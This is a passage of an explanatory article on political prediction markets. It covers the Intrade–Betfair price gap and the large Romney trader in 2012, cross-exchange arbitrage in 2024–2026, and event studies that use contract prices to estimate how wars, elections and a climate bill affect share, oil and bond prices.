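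The two exchanges had largely separate customers, because Intrade advertised to Americans and Betfair barred them, so the price gap may have reflected a disagreement between Americans and Europeans about Romney. Even without arbitrage, though, traders on each exchange could have looked at the other's price and changed their minds, and the two prices were not independent. In data on ten contracts, mostly from the primary season, the best forecast of a Betfair price 12 hours ahead gave about 60 percent of the weight to the current Intrade price and 40 percent to the current Betfair price. Betfair traders seem to have followed Intrade or reacted later to the same news, but a delay of some hours cannot explain a gap that lasted for months.

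Traders also had to trust both exchanges to pay, and Intrade was smaller and less formally run than Betfair. Soon after the election, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, took legal action against Intrade for accepting American customers. Intrade closed those customers' accounts and refunded them in full. It then discovered irregularities in its books, and in March 2013 it froze all remaining accounts. According to Rothschild and Pennock, the remaining customers also recovered all their money, but not until November 2013.

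People who traded on the gap in 2012 had time to withdraw their money before the freeze, but they couldn't have known that in advance. The risk of Intrade failing would still have had to be large to cancel out the profit. In the October example, a failure would hurt the trader only if Obama won, because only then would Intrade owe the trader $1. Even if Obama was certain to win, a profit of 10.2 cents would make up for a 10 percent chance of losing that dollar. After subtracting the highest estimate of fees and lost interest, the profit would still make up for a 4 percent chance. The risk might have kept cautious traders away, but it is harder to see why it would have kept everyone away.

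Costs and the risk of failure also don't explain why a bet on Romney consistently cost more on Intrade. Either Intrade's customers in general rated his chances higher than Betfair's did, or a few of them were betting a lot of money on him.

### The Romney trader

Rothschild and Sethi obtained Intrade's record of every trade in its 2012 presidential market, with account numbers instead of names. The record covers about 6,300 accounts and 287,000 transactions over two years. They sorted the 5,906 accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts by how consistently each favored one side and how long it held its bets.

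| Type of trader | Share of accounts | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the same side | 87% | 32% |
| Almost always bet on the same side | 2% | 26% |
| Mostly bet on the same side | 5% | 11% |
| Had little or no preference | 6% | 15% |
| Arbitrage, typically holding for under ten minutes | 1% | 16% |

Few of these traders bought when the price looked too low and sold when it looked too high, as informed traders do in standard financial theory. Most bet consistently on one candidate. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that news moved prices largely because committed traders on the two sides interpreted it differently. For example, good news for Obama would make his backers buy more eagerly until the price rose high enough for Romney's backers to bet against them.

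One account traded more than two million contracts, buying Romney contracts and selling Obama contracts. It supplied about a quarter of the money bet on Romney over the two years, and about a third in the last two weeks. It lost almost $6.9 million, by far the largest loss in the data.

On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 points and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Transaction records later showed that one trader was behind the offers that held the price in place. Standing offers this large are very unusual while election news is arriving. From 7:30 p.m., the trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes as others accepted the offers. Buying all the Obama contracts for sale near 70 points at 7:30 would have cost more than $100,000, and nobody could send new money to Intrade that quickly. Obama's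 price therefore stayed near 70 on Intrade while it climbed on Betfair.

At about 9 p.m. the trader withdrew, and Obama's price on Intrade jumped to the Betfair level. About an hour later the trader came back, bidding for Romney at a much lower price, and the gap returned.

This is strong evidence that a single trader kept the prices apart on election night. It explains the whole gap less convincingly, because the gap went back to March 2011. Obama also cost more on Betfair in 2008, by a similar amount, although that gap collapsed by mid-October. The Romney trader probably widened a gap that already existed.

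### Manipulation, belief or hedging?

Somebody who simply thought Romney would win should have preferred Betfair, where Rothschild and Pennock calculate that the trader's purchases in the last two weeks would have cost 20 to 25 percent less. They suspect that the trader wanted publicity for Romney, since a candidate who seems to have a good chance may find it easier to raise money and get supporters to vote. A loss of $7 million is small compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the 2012 presidential race. The trader also withdrew on election night just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, which fits this motive.

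But an American would have had difficulty using Betfair, and had few other places to bet millions of dollars on Romney. Betting on one side was also normal on Intrade. A person who thought Romney had a 60 percent chance would gladly have bought as many contracts as possible at 30 cents, and might well have placed the same offers. The trader came back at around 10 p.m., when it was too late to influence voters in the swing states, which fits sincere belief better than manipulation.

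Hedging is less plausible. Share prices had risen with George W. Bush's chances in 2004, so an investor who would lose money if they rose with Romney's chances in 2012 might have bought Romney contracts as insurance. But share-index futures fell slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate, and rose slightly when he won the election. Romney contracts would therefore have been poor insurance against movements in the whole market, although the trader could have been protecting an investment in particular companies.

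Manipulation seems the most likely motive for the election-night offers, mainly because of when they disappeared. Rothschild and Sethi call their evidence suggestive, and anonymous trading records can't support a much stronger conclusion. The trader's huge loss is weak evidence of manipulation, because a sincere bet can lose just as much. In 2024, commentators suspected manipulation when one trader placed enormous bets on Donald Trump. That trader stood to make almost $50 million after Trump won, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that the bets made prices more accurate.

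Earlier episodes on the two Dublin exchanges had been less damaging. In September and October 2004, sudden selling pushed down the price of Bush's re-election contract on TradeSports, but it soon recovered. In 2008, large purchases of John McCain contracts on Intrade led to a dispute over whether the buyer was manipulating the price or hedging. Rothschild and Sethi note that attempts at manipulation had historically failed, and that 2012 may be an exception. They think the Romney trader distorted the price modestly for several days and more substantially for a few hours. They doubt this helped Romney, because anyone could see that Betfair's price was different.

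### Do such gaps persist?

Prices still differ between exchanges. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges, Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets, during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities for arbitrage were most common in the final two weeks. The price gap between Betfair and Intrade had also grown as the 2012 election approached.

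Clinton and Huang also found that the prices of the Kamala Harris and Trump contracts failed to add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). This test is very strict, because a total of $1.01 would fail it even though trading costs would probably cancel out the extra cent. Some discrepancies were larger. Two days before the election, *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch* (Ma, 2024) reported PredictIt prices of 54 cents for Harris and 51 cents for Trump, a total of $1.05.

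*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) offers better evidence on arbitrage because it allows for trading costs. Gebele and Matthes used a language model to find matching or logically related contracts on ten exchanges up to August 2025, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They could compare prices on seven of the exchanges. Even where trading was heaviest, price gaps were typically 2 to 4 percent after costs. In the 2024 presidential race, the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket averaged about 3 cents before election night and sometimes stayed as high as 7 cents. That is smaller than the gap between Betfair and Intrade in the last months of the 2012 race. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) reports a larger average spread of 6.2 points for 2024, but six of its nine platforms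 were bookmakers, and Aktuğ and Torul did not remove the profit margins built into their odds.

Some contracts that look identical have different settlement rules. Kalshi's daily contract on New York's highest temperature uses readings from a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. In the 2024 election, Polymarket's contract depended on which candidate the television networks declared the winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. A trader who bet on opposite sides on the two exchanges could lose both bets only if the networks named one candidate and another took office. That possibility was so remote that it can hardly explain a price gap of several cents.

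A more likely cause is that traders must tie up money until the result, and Polymarket's rules make it possible to test this. In a race between A, B and C, a contract against A plus a contract against B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a contract on C. In many of its multi-outcome markets, Polymarket lets traders swap the first combination for the second at any time, but not the second for the first. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) examined order books from April and May 2026 and found that pricing errors traders could exploit with this swap were much rarer than errors in the opposite direction. Limited evidence suggests that they also disappeared sooner. Trading records up to the end of 2025 also support this explanation. Trades that used the swap made $1.086 million of an estimated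 $1.12 million in arbitrage profits, while complete sets of contracts that traders had to hold until the result made only $32,000. Traders have no comparable way to cancel a Kalshi position against a Polymarket one, so they must put up money on both exchanges and wait for the result.

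## What did the prices reveal about the effects of wars, elections and policies?

Economists also used TradeSports and Intrade prices to estimate what a war, an election or a law would do to the economy. They compared a contract's price with the prices of shares, oil and bonds, which depend on what investors expect.

### Dividing by the change in probability

An event study estimates an event's economic effect from how asset prices move when news about it arrives. Investors usually expect the event to some degree, so the movement understates its full effect. If they already give a bill an 80 percent chance of passing, share prices include most of its effect before the vote, and passage moves them by only the remaining fifth.

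Suppose a share index would be worth A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, and the event has probability p. Leaving aside interest and risk aversion, the index today is worth

S = pA + (1 − p)B.

If news changes p but leaves A and B alone, S changes by (A − B) times the change in p. The effect of the event is therefore

A − B = (change in S) / (change in p).

Researchers can estimate an event's effect on share prices by dividing the change in prices by the change in the event's probability. If shares fall 1 percent on news that cuts the event's chances by 25 points, this implies that the event would raise shares by 4 percent. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) describes the traditional version, in which the event becomes certain and researchers divide by 1 − π, where π is the event's prior probability, which they had to guess. A prediction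 market measures π and also lets researchers use partial changes in probability, including changes for events that never happen.

The calculation fails if the contract price mismeasures the change in p, or if the news that moved p also changed A or B.

### War in Iraq

In September 2002, TradeSports opened contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a stated date. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (2003), Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the contracts' prices to estimate the effects of a war. Their data end on February 6, 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

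The market was tiny, with a total turnover of $78,351 in the contract for June 2003. But the contract's price closely followed the odds of invasion that the *Slate* journalist William Saletan published most weekdays, with a correlation of 0.88. Saletan hadn't known that anyone was betting on the war.

The contract would also have paid out if Saddam had been ousted in a coup or gone into exile. Rumors in January 2003 that Arab leaders were trying to arrange his exile should have raised its price while making war less likely. But Saletan's odds of an invasion were consistently higher than the contract price, which suggests that traders thought a peaceful removal was unlikely.

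Leigh and colleagues concluded that a 10-point rise in the contract price raised the price of oil by about $1 a barrel and lowered the S&P 500 by about 1.5 percent. Scaled up to 100 points, these estimates imply that war would add $10 to the price of oil and cut American share prices by 15 percent. At the end of the data, the June contract stood at 75 points and oil at about $35, which implies an oil price of $37.50 with war and $27.50 without it.

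The scaled-up estimates varied with the way the prices were compared, especially for shares:

| Comparison | Oil, per barrel | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from one day to the next | +$5 | −4% |
| The same, adding the contract's next two changes | +$10 | −11% |
| Changes over 5 days | +$11 | −15% |
| Changes over 20 days | +$13 | −19% |
| Price levels | +$9 | −26% |

The one-day figures are probably too small because TradeSports prices reacted slowly. If shares fall today on news that moves the contract price tomorrow, a same-day comparison misses part of the connection. Comparing price levels can overstate the connection, because two prices that drift for months can look related by chance. The five-day figures are a reasonable compromise, but the evidence for a large fall in shares is stronger than the evidence that the fall would be 15 percent.

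The scaling is also an extrapolation. The June contract never traded below 37 or above 80 in the sample, so there are no share prices from times when war was certain or ruled out. Favorite-longshot bias would also inflate the estimated effect, because prices that lean toward 50 understate changes in probability. Rothschild's correction for election prices would turn 37 and 80 points into 29 and 92 percent. If it also held for the Saddam contract, the effects would shrink by about a third, to roughly $7 for oil and 10 percent for shares.

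Higher oil prices alone do not easily explain even a 10 percent fall in share prices. Futures prices implied that war would add only about $2 to the price of oil for delivery at the end of 2003, and nothing to the price for delivery in the next two years. Leigh and colleagues could not explain the fall by higher interest rates either, because bond yields fell as war became more likely, which should have helped shares. They concluded that investors expected war to reduce profits in other ways. Shares in airlines and information technology companies were among the most sensitive to the risk of war, while gold mining shares rose with it.

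Option prices suggested that the 15 percent was an average of very different scenarios. Leigh and colleagues estimated a 70 percent chance of a loss of up to 15 percent, a 20 percent chance of a loss of 15 to 30 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a larger loss. By this account, the most likely result once war began was a rally, as investors stopped fearing the worst cases. A rally would not have disproved the estimate, which makes it hard to test.

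Leigh and colleagues acknowledge that news of a coming invasion of Iraq could also have changed investors' expectations about the Bush administration's foreign policy and the likelihood of later wars. In that case, the 15 percent includes the expected cost of those wars too.

In *Political news and stock prices*, Amihud and Wohl (2004) found that a rise in the probability of Saddam's fall, as implied by the contract's price, lowered share prices before the war but raised them during it. A higher contract price before the invasion meant that a costly war was more likely, while a higher price during the war meant that it would end sooner.

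### The 2004 campaign

During 2004, share prices and the price of the TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election rose and fell together. A simple regression of one on the other implied that a Bush victory would raise the S&P 500 by about 20 percent, and several commentators drew that conclusion.

*Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) illustrates the mistake with a disappointing employment report published three weeks before the election. Bush's contract immediately fell by 1.5 points and S&P 500 futures by about 0.5 percent. Dividing the fall in futures by the fall in the contract gives an effect of 33 percent. But the weak economy was hurting both Bush's chances and share prices, and the report made shares less valuable whoever won, lowering both A and B in the notation above.

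Estimating how a Bush victory would affect share prices requires news that affects shares only by changing who is likely to win. The third presidential debate came close to meeting this requirement. Over three hours of debate and commentary, Bush's price fell by 3 points while share futures rose by 0.1 percent. Futures ordinarily move about that much in three hours at that time of day, so the estimate is rough. It puts the effect of a Bush victory between −9.3 and +2.7 percent, which rules out an effect of 20 percent.

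Election day provided much larger changes in probability:

| News | Bush's price | Shares | Implied effect of a Bush victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment report | −1.5 points | −0.5% | +33% |
| Third debate | −3 points | +0.1% | −3% |
| Leaked exit polls | −25 points | −1% | +4% |
| Vote count | +60 points | +1.5% | +2.5% |

The misleading exit polls lowered Bush's price from 55 to 30, and the vote count then raised it above 90. Investors learned little about the economy from either, except through what it indicated about who the next president would be. The two estimates are compatible because the 4 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

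TradeSports reacted more slowly than the futures market both times. Most of the fall in shares came between 2:50 and 3:30 p.m., while Bush's price kept falling until 5:30. In the evening, share futures began to recover 10 to 20 minutes before Bush's price did. A researcher who compared only the changes between 2:50 and 3:30 would have divided almost the whole fall in shares by only part of the fall in probability, and so overstated the effect.

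### The final estimates

Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, used all the price changes from noon on election day to 6 the next morning. They estimated

change in log(asset price) = α + β × (change in Bush's probability) + ε,

where β is the effect of a Bush presidency compared with a John Kerry presidency and ε is everything else that moved the asset. With changes over 10 minutes, the estimate for the S&P 500 was 1.5 percent. With changes over 30 minutes, which give TradeSports more time to catch up, it was 2.1 percent. Hourly changes gave similar results to half-hourly ones.

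Bush's victory also raised yields on ten-year government bonds by 0.11 to 0.12 percentage points and strengthened the dollar slightly. It added between $1.10 and $1.70 to the price of a barrel of oil for delivery that December. Yields on inflation-protected bonds rose too, so investors don't seem to have expected higher inflation. Snowberg and colleagues think investors expected tax cuts or spending that would stimulate the economy and increase government borrowing.

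The same regression on daily data from the campaign gives 9 percent for shares, or 24 percent using changes over 20 days. For oil, the 20-day regression gets the direction wrong, because Bush's chances rose as oil became cheaper. Cheap oil probably helped Bush, and this outweighed any effect of Bush on oil prices.

One objection is that people were still voting when the exit polls leaked. Reports that Kerry was ahead might have changed who voted, and traders in the two markets might have allowed for this differently. Snowberg and colleagues found no sign that voting patterns changed during the day in ways that fit this explanation. Their results also barely changed when they split the sample at 10 p.m., after polls had closed in every swing state.

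Bias in the contract price matters less for the election-day estimates than for the Iraq study, because prices are more accurate close to expiry. Rothschild's correction is probably too strong for a contract with hours to run, and even that would only reduce the two election-day estimates from 4 and 2.5 percent to 2.6 and 1.9 percent. Manipulation could distort the estimates more. If a trader held the contract price still while the news changed, as apparently happened on Intrade in 2012, a researcher would divide a real movement in share prices by a contract price change close to zero and get an estimate that was far too large.

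Snowberg and colleagues (2011) show how wrong researchers' estimates might have been without TradeSports prices. They consider three plausible times to start measuring share prices, three times to stop, and prior probabilities of a Bush win of 30, 50 and 90 percent. The 27 combinations give effects ranging from −7.5 to +12.8 percent. The rise in share futures between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. implies an effect of 1.5 percent if Bush's initial chance was 30 percent, but 10.6 percent if it was 90 percent. Only one combination gives 2.1 percent, and it assumes that Bush had a 50 percent chance at 8 p.m., when the TradeSports price implied a chance of about 30 percent.

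### Earlier presidents and control of Congress

The 2004 result might have reflected relief at keeping the same president rather than a preference for Republicans. The 2000 election helps separate the two because Bush was then challenging the party in power. No exchange tracked the candidates' chances of winning on election night, but an Australian bookmaker's odds that morning implied a 60 percent chance for Bush, so his chances could have fallen by at most 60 points when early results favored Al Gore. Dividing the fall in share prices by 60 points therefore gives a minimum effect. Using this method and a similar one for the later recovery, Snowberg and colleagues found that a Bush presidency raised the S&P 500 by at least 1.5 percent.

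For elections back to 1880, researchers took probabilities from several sources, mainly an outdoor betting market on the curb of Wall Street. They compared how far each result differed from these probabilities with the change in share prices from the last close before the vote to the first close after it. A Republican victory raised share prices by 2 to 3 percent.

Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov had found no reliable difference in 2003, using elections from 1928 to 1996. Their method in effect gave each candidate an even chance beforehand, so it treated Bill Clinton's widely expected re-election in 1996 as no less surprising than Harry Truman's upset victory in 1948. With even chances, the estimated Republican effect for those years is 1.3 percent (standard error 0.9). Using betting odds for the same elections raises it to 3.0 percent (standard error 1.2). Random errors in measuring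 surprise push a regression's estimate toward zero, so better probabilities should produce a larger estimate.

This historical evidence supports the 2004 result but is less precise, because a full day or more of other news affects each observation. The standard error from the single night in 2004 is half that from 124 years of elections.

Santa-Clara and Valkanov also found that shares earned much higher returns under Democratic presidents. Both findings can be true, because an event study measures what investors expect when they learn who won, not what the president later achieves. Investors may have misjudged Democrats, or Democratic presidents may have been lucky. A rise in share prices also doesn't mean that the country is better off. Investors could have bid up shares because they expected Bush to favor shareholders over workers, or existing companies over new competitors.

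Control of Congress affects share prices much less than control of the presidency. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Party Influence in Congress and the Economy*, studied the 2006 midterm elections. The Republicans' chance of keeping the Senate, as implied by prediction market prices, rose from 70 percent to above 90 after early exit polls, then fell to 10 as Virginia and Missouri finished counting. Losing the Senate lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.2 percent, and losing the House had no detectable effect. The same method gave an effect of 0.6 percent for the Senate in 2002. The published version (2007) estimates that a majority in one chamber has 10 to 30 percent of the effect of the presidency.

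Shares fell slightly in the 2006 election as divided government became more likely, which is evidence against many commentators' belief that investors prefer a president and Congress from different parties. A traditional study could have reached either conclusion, depending on the period it measured. Including the day after the vote, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned and shares rose, would have made the Democrats' capture of the House appear to raise share prices by more than 2 percent. Ending the period earlier would have made it appear to lower them by about as much.

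In 2008, some commentators repeated the error from 2004. Barack Obama's Intrade price rose as shares fell in June and July, with a correlation of about −0.9, and they wrote of an "Obama Slump". The 2011 paper argues that a worsening economy was much more likely to be hurting both share prices and the chances of John McCain, the candidate of the party in power.

### A climate bill that never passed

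Reverse causation is less of a problem when a policy affects a narrow group of assets. In his campaign for the 1996 Republican nomination, Steve Forbes promised a flat tax that would have ended the tax exemption for interest on municipal bonds. Joel Slemrod and Timothy Greimel (1999) linked the price of a Forbes contract to the extra interest that investors demanded on those bonds, whose prices were unlikely to decide a primary.

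Kyle Meng applied similar reasoning to the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed the bill in 2009, but the Senate did not. In *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost of Proposed Climate Policy* (2017), Meng used a rule in the bill that would have given free permits to industries above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so differences in their share returns as the bill's prospects changed should reflect the value of the free permits.

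Meng used changes in the probability implied by Intrade's contract on cap-and-trade legislation to estimate how large those differences would be if the bill were certain to pass. Meng then calculated a permit price of between $5 and $19 per ton of carbon dioxide. Under cap-and-trade, this price equals the cost of cutting emissions by one more ton. A traditional event study could not have produced this estimate, because the bill never became certain to pass. Comparing companies also removes the effect of news that affects all of them equally, such as an employment report, which would distort a study of the whole market.

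Meng and Ashwin Rode then estimated which companies would have gained or lost from the bill, and compared this with their lobbying spending. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) finds that lobbying by expected losers was more effective than lobbying by expected winners. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion. This figure depends on more assumptions than the permit price, including a model of how companies compete for influence and an estimate of the damage from the extra emissions.

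### Conditional contracts

In their 2004 survey, Wolfers and Zitzewitz proposed contracts that would measure an event's expected effect directly. An exchange could have listed one contract that paid the future price of oil if Saddam fell and another that paid it if he stayed, with each refunding its buyers if its condition wasn't met. The difference between their prices would show how much higher traders expected oil to be if he fell, so researchers wouldn't have to wait months for the probability of war to change.

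Such contracts still measure correlation. In January 2004, contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that the Democrats would win 55 percent of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards, but only 50 percent if they nominated Kerry. Edwards had only a 15 percent chance of the nomination, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that he would probably have needed an outstanding campaign to win it. The 55 percent was a forecast for the case in which he had run that campaign, so it was not an estimate of how he would do if the party picked him because of the market price.

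They suggested adding contracts on an outside event, such as a scandal that ruined Edwards's main rival without affecting how Edwards would do in November. Comparing prices with and without the scandal would show how well he would do if he won the nomination by luck. The scheme needs five contracts, including some on very unlikely combinations of events, whose prices are least reliable. In 2011, Snowberg and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to use it.
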